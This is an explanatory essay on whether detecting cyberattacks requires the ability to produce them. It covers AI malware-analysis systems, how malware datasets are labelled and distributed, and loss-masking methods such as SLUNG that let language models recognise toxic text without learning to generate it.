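Human analysts explain malware by reverse engineering it, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. They often start with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into approximate, readable code in a language like C, and then read the result to determine the program's purpose. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), AI agents for reverse engineering also work on decompiled programs. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) gives a language model the output of two decompilers, Ghidra and RetDec, because behaviour that one obscures may be clearer in the other.

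In Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), the company describes a prototype that tries to automate the whole process:

1. Automated tools identify the type of file, its structure and the parts worth examining.
2. Frameworks such as Ghidra and angr reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run.
3. A language model examines functions one after another, calling on decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, and summarises what each important function does.
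4. The system adds every finding to a "chain of evidence" that people can check afterwards.
5. A validator compares claims in the draft report with that evidence and with statements from human experts.
6. The system writes a final report and gives a verdict.

One of the published reports describes a program with a function that finds and terminates antivirus processes, and explains that malware typically does this to avoid detection. The report also wrongly suggests that another function was meant to interfere with analysis, a claim the validator flagged as unsupported. No classifier described so far produces a similar account of what the code does and why it is harmful, with unsupported claims marked.

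Microsoft first tested Project Ire on Windows drivers, programs that let Windows communicate with hardware. Some were known to be malicious, and the rest came from Windows Update. Precision was 0.98 and recall 0.83, with 2% of benign drivers wrongly flagged. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. All were newer than the language models' training data. Precision was 0.89, but recall was only 0.26, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files.

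Together, these three figures imply that a little over half of the difficult files were malicious. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 1% of alarms would be correct at the same rates, so it makes sense to use Project Ire for difficult cases but not as a general scanner. Both tests measured only its verdicts, and a system can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Microsoft published two sample reports but no figures on how often the system's explanations were right.

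*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, comes closer to testing understanding. It includes 609 multiple-choice questions about reports generated by running malware in a sandbox. A language model drafted the questions, and security experts checked and edited every one. The malware included ransomware, programs that steal passwords and programs that disable security software. A question could have up to ten correct options, and an answer counted only if it included all of them and no others.

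The models scored between about 23% and 34%, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. These figures were corrected after researchers at Microsoft reported a bug in the benchmark's code. Models that reason at length before answering gained far less than they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained these models to reason about security.

The strict scoring makes the results look worse than they are. On a question with ten options, a model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right only 35% of the time. The models were also older than GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The questions test how well a model interprets a log of behaviour, not how well it reads the program itself.

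Trident, the system by Saul and colleagues, is a more recent example. Its language model wrote detection rules that still caught malware a year later, which requires picking out what matters in a report. Writing such rules comes closer to the third task than giving only a verdict does, although Saul and colleagues also scored the rules by how well they detected malware.

None of these systems can replace the malware classifier in the existence proof, because their language models can write programs as well as read them. *LLM4CodeRE* (2026) notes that models such as Qwen2.5-Coder perform well at summarising, translating and writing code. Being able to write code doesn't mean a model can write working malware, which would need a separate test. But a system shows that explaining attacks doesn't require the ability to produce them only if it demonstrably lacks that ability, and nobody has shown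 this for Project Ire or the models in CyberSOCEval. Nor do these systems show that explaining attacks requires the ability to produce them, since a system can have both abilities without one depending on the other.

Explaining how malware works may be closer to producing it than classifying it is, because a detailed explanation of how a program disables antivirus software is also a partial specification for another program that does the same. Someone who could explain any malware in this detail would still need to know how to program, but would be missing less of what is needed to write malware than a classifier that only outputs a score such as 0.97.

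### Whether a reliable trace is enough

An antivirus product can block a harmful program without identifying why it is harmful. Similarly, a smoke alarm detects particles in the air rather than fire, but it is useful as long as it sounds when the house is burning and stays quiet otherwise. On this view, detection requires only a feature that reliably accompanies malice, and step 1 of the argument is plainly true. That step requires only performance far above chance, and a classifier that catches 81.5% of malware from families absent from its training data meets that standard if its false positive rate is low.

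Malware authors, however, try to avoid detection, and they can change a file's headers or use a different packer while leaving the attack intact. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% to 17% of the benign programs packed with the missing packer for six of the packers, and 44% to 83% for the other three. After training on all nine, it missed about 42% of the packed malware that they had collected from real computers, where attackers often write their own packers. A classifier that relied on what programs do would not have been affected by the packer in this way.

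The objection that a classifier recognises only the traces of attacks is serious for anyone who relies on the classifier for protection, but less so for the claim that a system can detect attacks without being able to produce them. Anyone who raises the objection has to say what would count as recognising an attack. If only a system able to reconstruct the attack would count, then recognition requires the ability to produce attacks by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. A fairer standard is whether detection survives changes to incidental features. Static classifiers often do badly by that standard, but behaviour-based classifiers, which also cannot write malware, have done better in at least some tests.

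Understanding doesn't guarantee detection either. Project Ire examines the code, yet it missed about three-quarters of the malware in a set of files that Microsoft's other systems had failed to classify. However, a person or system that understands attacks can work out why an unfamiliar program is harmful before anyone has labelled similar ones. A classifier that relies on traces has to wait for new labelled samples whenever attackers change those traces, so somebody else has to recognise the new attacks first.

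## Where the labels come from

A sceptic could object that building a malware classifier still takes offensive knowledge, and that the classifier looks harmless only because this knowledge stays with the people and tools that label its training files. Whether this is right depends on how those people and tools identify malicious files.

### How EMBER2024 labels a file

Antivirus products supply most of the labels in large collections, usually through VirusTotal. When someone submits a file, VirusTotal first looks for stored results under the file's hash and forwards the file to antivirus vendors only if it finds none, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025). VirusTotal doesn't give an overall verdict. *MH-1M* (2025) describes a report in which 34 of 72 products flag a file, and the user has to decide how to label it.

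Joyce and colleagues labelled the files in EMBER2024 as follows:

1. Each day they found files that people had first submitted to VirusTotal that day, and fetched the reports within 24 hours.
2. They fetched the reports again at least 90 days after the first submission. Every file that looked benign also had to have a scan at least 30 days after submission, and they requested one themselves if necessary.
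3. They labelled a file malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it. Products count as related if, for example, one company licenses the other's detection engine or has bought the other company.
4. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it.
5. They discarded the rest.

The delay prevents some serious mistakes. No product flagged the 6,315 evasive files at first, so a single early scan would have labelled all of them benign. The gap between zero and five also reduces errors, because if one product changes its verdict, that can move a benign file into the discarded group but cannot cause it to be labelled malicious.

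But discarding the disputed files probably makes the benchmark easier. *LAMDA* (2025), a study of Android malware, found that requiring more antivirus products to agree excludes many possibly malicious files and leaves malware that is easier to distinguish from harmless apps. The EMBER2024 detector's 94.48% detection rate therefore applies to files on which antivirus products broadly agree.

### Tracing a label to its source

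Joyce and colleagues print part of a report on an invented file, in which Microsoft's verdict is "TrojanDownloader:Win32/Nemucod!ml". The ending "ml" appears to mean that Microsoft detected the file using machine learning. If so, one of the five votes needed for a malicious label came from another classifier. Other votes might come from a signature or a heuristic (a general rule about suspicious features). Some of them may originate in an incident in which the program did visible damage.

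| Source of the verdict | Understanding of the attack | Ability to build one |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst studies the file and writes a signature | Needed, at least enough to tell that the file is harmful | Not needed |
| Software generates a signature from labelled malware | Not needed at this step | Not needed |
| A heuristic flags suspicious features | Its author needs to know what malware tends to do | Not needed |
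| Another classifier scores the file | Not needed, but the classifier had to get labels from somewhere | Not needed |
| Somebody sees the program do damage | Only enough to recognise the damage | Not needed |

The last column covers only what the work requires. Many of the people doing it could probably write malware, since an analyst who can work out from machine code how a program encrypts files is not far from being able to write a simple version. But the analyst's job is done once the signature matches the malware and doesn't match harmless programs.

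Analysts also examine only a small share of files closely. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on WeLiveSecurity by the antivirus company ESET, said that much of a virus laboratory's analysis had to be manual, but that with tens of thousands of samples a day, laboratories needed to automate as much as possible. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) reported that McAfee alone received over 300,000 files a day. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes signature databases as a mix of patterns from manual analysis and patterns generated by software.

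The source of a file's label can also change over time. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) explains that new malware often gets a generic or heuristic label at first, then a more specific one when vendors add signatures for it.

### How often verdicts change

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had VirusTotal scan 14,423 Windows programs every day for over a year. The 65 products they tracked changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were part of reversals in which a product soon returned to its earlier verdict. About two-thirds of the changes coincided with an update to the product. Another 15% occurred between consecutive scans by the same version of a product with the same update date, and the researchers could not explain them.

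Requiring several products to agree hides most of this instability. With a threshold of one product, 41.6% of the files had both labels at some point during the year, compared with 3.1% at a threshold of two. Labels became unstable again at a threshold of 40, with 30.2% of files affected. EMBER2024's threshold of five is in the stable range, but the 2018 EMBER dataset's threshold of more than 40 was not. Of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 used a threshold of one and 104 relied on a single scan.

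The number of products that flag an app can also stay the same while individual products change their verdicts. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes an app that one product had started flagging and another had stopped flagging, which left the total unchanged.

Over longer periods, verdicts mostly move towards malicious. Miller and colleagues studied 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2014. Among those scanned more than once, 29.6% gained five or more detections between the first and last scan, while 0.25% lost five or more. Vendors apparently prefer missing malware to blocking harmless programs, and add detections as they learn more.

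This makes later labels more accurate, but using them in training can make a classifier look better than it would be in practice. When Miller and colleagues trained only on labels available at the time, their classifier detected 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Training on labels from later scans raised this to 91%, but an antivirus company could not have had those labels in time.

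EMBER2024 may have a milder version of this problem. Files from roughly the last three months of its training period reached the 90-day mark only after the test period had begun, so some of their labels may depend on verdicts made after the first test files appeared. Nobody can tell from the published results how much difference this makes.

### How often the labels are wrong

A stable label can still be wrong. To measure errors, Zhu and colleagues needed files they knew to be malicious or harmless without relying on an antivirus product. They made 120 disguised copies of four known ransomware programs, using commercial tools that obfuscate code, and 80 disguised copies of two harmless programs. They also compiled 156 ordinary programs from source code.

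The products flagged almost none of the ordinary programs. But about three-quarters flagged at least one disguised harmless program, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. A quarter of 65 products is about 16, so these alone would give each disguised program about 11 malicious votes on average. EMBER2024's rule would probably have labelled many of the disguised programs malicious, even after excluding related products.

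More recent studies also find unreliable labels. *AndroTruth* (2025) compared Android malware family names derived from antivirus products with names verified by experts, and found the automated names substantially unreliable. Naming a family is harder than deciding whether a file is malicious, so this is weaker evidence that the labels "malicious" and "benign" are unreliable.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares scanners on 67,453 "skills", packages of instructions and files that extend what an AI agent can do. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them and a specialised scanner flagged 48.71%, with little overlap. The scanners disagreed largely because they inspect different things.

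Random errors in the labels do surprisingly little harm. Suppose that a file with certain features has a probability p of being malicious, that a share a of malicious files are wrongly labelled benign, and that a share b of benign files are wrongly labelled malicious. The probability that the file has a malicious label is then

b + (1 − a − b)p

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, a file with a p of 0.9 has a 72.5% chance of a malicious label, and one with a p of 0.1 has a 12.5% chance. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, a file with a higher p always has a higher chance of a malicious label, so a classifier with enough examples can still learn the right ranking.

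Errors that depend on a file's features are more damaging, as *LAMDA* notes. If antivirus products wrongly flag 60% of harmless packed files and make no other mistakes, a packed file with a p of 0.1 has a 64% chance of a malicious label, while an unpacked file with a p of 0.5 has a 50% chance. A classifier trained on these labels would rank the safer file as more dangerous. The results on disguised programs suggest that real antivirus products make errors of this kind.

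### Training on other detectors' verdicts

EMBER2024's test labels come from the same products as its training labels. If those products share a mistake, a classifier that learns it is scored as correct on the test. Strictly speaking, the benchmark therefore measures how well a classifier predicts what antivirus products will later agree on. Miller and colleagues noticed a similar circularity when they compared antivirus products. A product that wrongly flags a file makes the file more likely to be labeled malicious, which lowers the product's measured false positive rate.

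A threshold of five protects against this only if the products' verdicts are independent. If 70 products each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files at random, five or more would agree on about seven harmless files in 10,000. If 69 of them instead copied the 70th, they would all agree on 100 in 10,000.

Real products are somewhere in between. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six whose daily verdicts were nearly identical on about 98% of files. One reason for such similarities, according to AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2023* (2023), is that vendors license detection engines to each other. Joyce and colleagues' rule allows for known arrangements of this kind. But another closely matched group included products from Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, which are separate companies. These products may have been right about the same files or relied on the same outside information.

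In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky publicised an experiment on whether vendors copy each other's detections. According to WeLiveSecurity, Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were also detecting the files Kaspersky had falsely flagged. ESET, a competitor whose product was not among the 14, pointed out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files and that one only called them suspicious. Some may also have used heuristics that react to unusual programs. Still, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement by a Kaspersky analyst and an ESET researcher, called the spread of false detections between vendors "a major issue".

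The experiment is old, and vendors may have become more careful since. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that they came to trust shared databases less and did more research of their own. The experiment still shows that a malicious label can spread without anyone analysing the file, even when the file contains no attack. Copying a verdict requires no knowledge of how to carry out an attack, but it doesn't make the verdict any more likely to be true, so somebody eventually has to check what the program does.

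A classifier can still do better than the products that labelled its training data. In the data from Miller and colleagues, 6,873 malicious files were missed by every vendor when they first appeared. The classifier caught 44% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. But it had help from 80 simulated expert reviews a day, for which the researchers used antivirus verdicts from months later.

### Labels that need little knowledge of attacks

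Zhu and colleagues' experiment is an example of labelling by observed harm. The researchers ran each disguised copy of the ransomware in a virtual machine and confirmed that it still encrypted files and displayed a ransom note. Anyone can recognise that as an attack without knowing how the encryption works. The 156 ordinary programs were even easier to label, since the researchers had compiled them from the source code of well-known projects.

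The example has several limits. Somebody else had already identified the four original programs as ransomware. The researchers chose ransomware partly because its effects are easy to verify, whereas a victim may not notice a program that copies passwords. They also used the files to test antivirus products, not to train a classifier, which would need far more than 120 malicious samples.

People who know little about attacks can more easily supply labels for harmless software. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, checks for false alarms with an independently collected set of clean files, though it acknowledges in *False Alarm Test March 2022* that no complete collection of legitimate software exists. *Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that attackers sometimes hide malware in programs from well-known sites, so a trusted source does not guarantee that a file is clean. Users can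 help correct some errors. According to AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025*, one customer's report of a false alarm can lead to a good deal of engineering work, and the customer only needs to notice that a familiar program has stopped working.

Honeypots are another way to collect malware. A honeypot is a computer that exists only to attract attackers, so nobody has a legitimate reason to install anything on it, and any program that appears there is probably malicious. But whoever sets it up needs some idea of what attackers look for, and it will miss malware that depends on a person opening an email or that targets a particular company.

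Combining these sources would also risk shortcut learning. If all the malware came from honeypots and all the harmless programs from software companies, a classifier might learn to recognise commercial installers instead of malware. It could then be useless on programs from other sources, even if every label were correct.

Imperfect labels can still improve detection. Miller and colleagues also simulated reviewers who recognised only 90% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones. The classifier's detection rate fell from 89% to 82% but stayed well above the 72% it reached without reviewers. Labels from people with little expertise might therefore be useful if they are moderately reliable and their mistakes are not concentrated on particular kinds of file.

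### The classifier and the process that made it

The finished EMBER2024 detector runs without the analysts whose signatures contributed to its labels, and it only outputs a score. It therefore still shows that a system can detect attacks without being able to produce them, even if those analysts could produce them.

The process of making the detector relied on people who understood attacks, and some of them could very likely have written malware. Attackers had also written the samples. The detector's inability to produce attacks is therefore no evidence that defenders could have made it without anyone on their side having that ability. The best evidence would come from people without that ability training a detector, using only labels from observed harm and known-good software. The detector would also have to do well on files whose labels came from a different source. The ransomware experiment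 shows only that labelling can sometimes be that simple.

The sceptic also needs evidence, because even if every malware analyst could write malware, their labels might not depend on that ability. Many film critics could shoot a film, but they don't need to in order to review one. A fairer test would compare how accurately files are labelled by analysts who can write malware and by equally experienced analysts who cannot.

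Only the detector's abilities matter to a company that wants to give customers a detector without giving them a way to attack. The objection is more serious for a company that hopes to do without its analysts, because concept drift means the detector will keep needing new labels.

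## Exposure to attack artifacts and the ability to produce attacks

Malware analysts and malware classifiers both learn from attacks, but only the analysts might be able to write one. What a learner gains from attacks depends on the form they come in and on what its training rewards.

### Where exposure and ability begin

Exposure, as defined earlier, covers only what a system received in training. A trained classifier that scans a virus on a laptop gains no exposure, because scanning doesn't change its weights. The same is true of a language model that reads a malicious file in a user's message. People have no separate training stage, so everything they have read or studied counts.

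A model has the ability to produce attacks if it can output an attack that wasn't in its input. Reciting a malicious program memorised in training therefore counts, but repeating one the user pasted in doesn't. Code that fails to run doesn't count either. A model that could write an attack but refuses to still has the ability.

A complete list of a system's training data would show whether it has been exposed to attack artifacts. It is harder to rule out that the system can produce attacks. One working attack proves that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that somebody asked in the wrong way.

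### Grades of exposure

A system can be exposed to attack artifacts by receiving ten behaviour logs or ten million live viruses, so it helps to record the form of the exposure as well as the amount.

| Form | What the learner receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A fingerprint that identifies one file | Everything about the file's contents |
| Feature vector | Counts, sizes and header values | The order of the instructions |
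| Behaviour log | What the program did in one run | The code, and anything it did not do in that run |
| Disarmed binary | The whole program, altered so that it won't start | A few header values |
| Raw bytes | The working program | The programmer's comments and most names |
| Source code | The program as its author wrote it | Often the reason for each step |
| Written explanation | What the attack does and why it works | Often the code |
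| Practice task | A goal, and feedback on each attempt | Sometimes a finished example |

The order is approximate. For example, a short news story about a virus is a written explanation, but it would help a programmer far less than the virus's source code would. Practice tasks come last because the learner has to produce something and finds out whether it worked.

Public datasets cover most of the upper half of the table. *EMBER2024* supplies feature vectors, hashes and labels. *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (2023) lists several smaller collections, including ClaMP, which has only the headers of about 5,000 files, and Mal-API-2019, which has logs of the API calls made by about 7,000 programs. MalImg represents about 10,000 malicious programs as grey-scale pictures. If every pixel keeps the exact value of one byte, a picture exposes as much of the program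 as the file does.

A 2015 Microsoft competition went further and released disassembled code and bytecode from around 20,000 malicious programs, according to Anderson and Roth. Whole malicious files are also easy to find. Joyce and colleagues counted 41,680,896 available for download from VirusShare, a public malware repository.

Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, released 9,919,251 disarmed malicious programs, along with feature vectors for almost 20 million malicious and benign files. They disarmed each program by setting to zero the two header fields that specify the type of processor it needs and the Windows environment it runs in. This prevents the program from starting but leaves its code and data in place. A network that reads bytes would therefore receive nearly the same input from a disarmed program as from a live one.

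A dataset can also contain material that a classifier trained on it never receives. The classifiers published with SOREL-20M were trained on feature vectors in the EMBER format, not on the ten million programs included in the same release.

### Why some datasets leave out the files

Much of the reason is legal. Anderson and Roth cite the copyright on harmless programs and the terms of VirusTotal, which sells access to files but forbids customers to pass them on. Harang and Rudd also left out the harmless files because of possible intellectual property claims, so anyone can download millions of malicious programs from their dataset but no harmless ones.

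Safety is another reason not to distribute the malware itself, though Anderson and Roth were mainly worried about accidents. People outside the security field might download a large malware collection without knowing to open it only on an isolated machine. This concern seems reasonable, since Joyce and colleagues report that students as young as high school age use EMBER.

When a dataset leaves out the files, researchers who have only its feature vectors cannot invent new features or train a network on raw bytes. The published hashes can partly make up for this. *RS-Del* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers, trying to recreate an older dataset that came without its files, used the published hashes to get the malicious programs from VirusShare. Withholding files therefore does more to protect careless users than to hinder determined ones, at least when the files are available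 elsewhere.

In *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020), Sophos AI addressed the possible misuse of SOREL-20M. It argued that making the programs run again would take knowledge, skill and time, and that attackers had easier and cheaper sources. The malware had also been circulating for a while, so Sophos AI expected that most antivirus products would recognise it and that the servers controlling it were already offline.

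These arguments are about how much the release adds to what attackers already have, and the size of VirusShare supports them. But the claims about antivirus products and servers were expectations, and the company had an interest in defending its dataset. It also conceded that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the disarmed samples or use them to assemble attack tools.

Even feature vectors have some offensive uses. With help from the language model GPT-4o, Joyce and colleagues classed 18.1% of papers citing the first EMBER dataset as offensive research, such as work on evading malware classifiers. But evasion research usually starts from existing malware.

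### The four combinations

If exposure and ability really are separate, all four combinations of them should be possible.

| | Can produce attacks | Cannot produce attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to attacks | A malware analyst who is also a good programmer | A malware classifier |
| Not exposed to attacks | A skilled programmer who has never seen malware | A classifier for handwritten digits |

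The programmer who has never seen malware is the doubtful case. Somebody must have written the first malicious program with none to study, but even that person may have read about the idea beforehand, and a written explanation counts as exposure. Today almost any programmer has at least heard of ransomware from the news. Skilled programmers with no exposure are probably very rare, though it is common for them never to have read malicious code.

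That programmer could write some kinds of malware. A backup program may copy a person's documents, encrypt the copies and send them to another computer. A thief could use much of the same code. Malware, as defined here, includes software that acts without its users' consent, and their consent is not part of the code. The ability to write simple malware can therefore come almost entirely from ordinary programming.

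A more sophisticated attack, such as a program that breaks into a well-defended computer, may depend on an obscure flaw that most programmers would not know where to look for. But the first person to discover a flaw has no earlier attack on it to copy. Exposure to older attacks probably makes the flaw easier to find, but the discoverer cannot have learned of it from them.

Image generators offer a rough comparison. In *How Training Data Drives Unsafe Image Generation*, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even when the generators' training images included no unsafe ones. Some of this apparent ability without exposure came from each generator's text encoder, a separately trained network that turns the user's request into numbers. With a safer encoder, the share of unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. The remaining 9.6% could come from combining harmless ideas, which is roughly what the programmer does, or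 from mistakes in judging which images are unsafe.

### What training rewards

A language model and a malware classifier can receive exactly the same malicious file and learn very different things from it. Training adjusts a system to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. For a text made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ, a language model's loss is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

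where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A classifier that reads the same text has the loss

L = −log p(correct label | x₁, …, xₙ)

The harmless line of code "total = price * quantity" can be counted as five tokens. If a language model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss on the line is 3.47 and its chance of writing the exact line is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.53 and the chance rises to 59%.

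A language model writes a given text with probability e^−L, where L is its total loss on that text, so every training step that lowers its loss on a piece of malicious code makes it more likely to write that code. A classifier's loss also falls, from 0.69 to 0.11, when the probability it assigns to the correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But this makes no token of the code more likely, because the classifier doesn't assign probabilities to tokens.

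Whether a model learns to produce attacks from malware samples depends less on its architecture than on its training loss. A developer could show a language model a malicious program followed by the word "malicious" and calculate the loss only on that word. This would train the model to classify programs, even though it can generate text. The model might still be able to write malware, but that ability would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on code.

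The loss determines what training rewards, but a network may learn more than the loss requires. For example, some image classifiers contain enough information to guide the creation of convincing pictures. If a language model reads harmful text without being trained to predict it, an experiment is therefore needed to find out how far the model can recognize such text without being able to produce it.

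### Filtering toxic text

The relevant experiments use toxic language, meaning insulting, obscene or threatening text. Researchers can find large amounts of it online, and a model that produces it does little damage in a laboratory.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For some models, they removed documents that Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 61% of the documents. The researchers measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) to identify toxic language in labelled examples.

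Stricter filtering reduced toxic output but also made the models worse at identifying toxicity. An "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best results on identification.

Less data could explain some of the loss, since a strict filter removes a lot of text. Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. Longpre and colleagues left out one type of source at a time from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The changes below are relative to a model trained on the full collection.

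| Source left out | Share of data removed | Change in identification | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | −0.4% | +0.8% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Code | 19.1% | +0.2% | +0.6% |

Removing books made the model worse at identifying toxicity, but removing almost three times as much code did not. Books and web pages contain the most toxic text in the collection, so the type of text evidently matters as well as the amount.

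The differences are small. Leaving out Common Crawl, for instance, lowered the identification score from 88.7 to 85.3 on one test set and from 90.8 to 90.0 on another. Training so many models takes a lot of compute, so the researchers did not repeat the experiments to see how much the results vary by chance. Fine-tuning may also have hidden part of the effect, because it gave even the heavily filtered models labelled examples of toxic language. The researchers used Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the models' outputs, so its mistakes could affect both sides of the comparison.

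Even so, one would expect this pattern from the language model's loss. Ordinary training on toxic text exposes a model to that text and gives it practice producing it, and filtering removes both. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should favour the ability to identify toxicity during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards, by methods such as training the model to follow instructions.

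### Reading without practising

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, argue that attackers can often get around restrictions added after pretraining. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), is meant to avoid teaching the model to produce toxic text in the first place, while still letting it read some.

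Software first gives every token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is not. The loss is then

L = −Σ [lᵢ f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

For a low-risk token, lᵢ is 0 and only the usual term remains. For a high-risk token, lᵢ is 1 and the function f replaces the usual term. Wang and colleagues tried two choices of f:

- In masked SLUNG, f is 0. The model is neither rewarded nor penalised for the probability it gives a high-risk token. This is loss masking.
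- In unlikelihood SLUNG, f is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the high-risk token. The loss grows as p rises, so training pushes p down.

Suppose a post contains the words "That idiot insulted everyone", and only "idiot" is high-risk. The losses below use invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
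| idiot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| insulted | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| everyone | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training would mostly make "idiot" more likely, because that token has the largest loss. Unlikelihood training would make it less likely. If the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the unlikelihood loss would be 2.30 instead of 0.11.

With either version of SLUNG, the model still reads "idiot" before it predicts "insulted". A model that represents "idiot" as a hostile word predicts the following words better, so training improves that representation even though it never rewards the model for writing the word. A filter that deleted "idiot" would also remove this opportunity to learn what the word means.

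### The toxicity experiment

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had already filtered toxic text out of its training data, which made it easier to attribute any change to the new material. The developers had also published intermediate versions, so Wang and colleagues could take one from near the end of pretraining and repeat training on the last four billion tokens with some documents replaced.

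The replacements were Reddit posts from 2023 that had failed the original toxicity filter, totaling about 212 million tokens. A post can fail the filter and still be mostly harmless, so a classifier scored each sentence separately. Sentences labeled clean contained about 97 million tokens, possibly toxic ones 81 million, and definitely toxic ones 34 million. The definitely toxic sentences made up less than 1% of the four billion tokens.

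The researchers compared five versions of the model. The control was the original OLMo 1B, without the Reddit posts.

| Version | Reads toxic sentences | Training on toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | None |
| Low-risk baseline | No, only the clean Reddit sentences | None |
| Toxic baseline | Yes | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Yes | No loss on possibly or definitely toxic ones |
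| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Yes | Ordinary loss on possibly toxic ones, penalty on definitely toxic ones |

To measure toxic output, Wang and colleagues had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective API. To measure recognition, they used a linear probe. A language model turns a comment into a long list of numbers, and a probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The team trained each probe on 8,000 labelled comments and tested it on 2,000 others.

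The toxic baseline produced far more toxic text than any other version. The control produced the least but was also the worst at recognizing it. Both versions of SLUNG recognized toxic text better than even the toxic baseline, while producing far less of it. Reading only the clean Reddit sentences did not improve recognition.

Two of these comparisons separate the effects of exposure and practice. The low-risk baseline and masked SLUNG were both trained to predict clean Reddit sentences, but only masked SLUNG was also shown the toxic sentences around them, and only masked SLUNG improved at recognition. Exposure therefore seems to have helped. The toxic baseline and masked SLUNG were shown the same kinds of text, but only the toxic baseline was trained to predict the toxic sentences. Its output was much more toxic, which suggests that practice in predicting those sentences made the difference.

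Each probe learned from 8,000 labels, so a high score means that the model's numbers contain information from which a small classifier can learn to recognise toxicity. It doesn't mean that the language model would call a comment toxic if asked. Every version of the model got the same kind of probe, so the differences between versions still come from pretraining. Together, the language model and the probe resemble a malware classifier.

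SLUNG's advantage remained after Wang and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, although all the models became better at recognition. In a smaller experiment with one billion tokens, they varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. More toxic text improved recognition in both the toxic baseline and masked SLUNG. It also increased toxic output in both, but much less with loss masking.

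Penalising toxic sentences through unlikelihood training also apparently made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless ones in a similar style. On clean Reddit text, Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.14 with masked SLUNG and 17.91 with unlikelihood SLUNG. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as roughly the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among, so lower is better.

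### Facts about people the model does not name

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn facts about a person without learning to write the person's name. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on descriptions of fictional authors, whom it could not have known about beforehand, and marked the names as high-risk. They then asked the model questions that included the names and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

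| Version | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. After masked training, the model usually wrote "he" or "she" instead, or left out the subject. It also gave about three-quarters as many fully correct answers as the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

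Masking discouraged names even though it put no penalty on them, probably because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Wherever the loss applies, the correct token is something other than a name, and making that token more likely makes everything else less likely, including the names.

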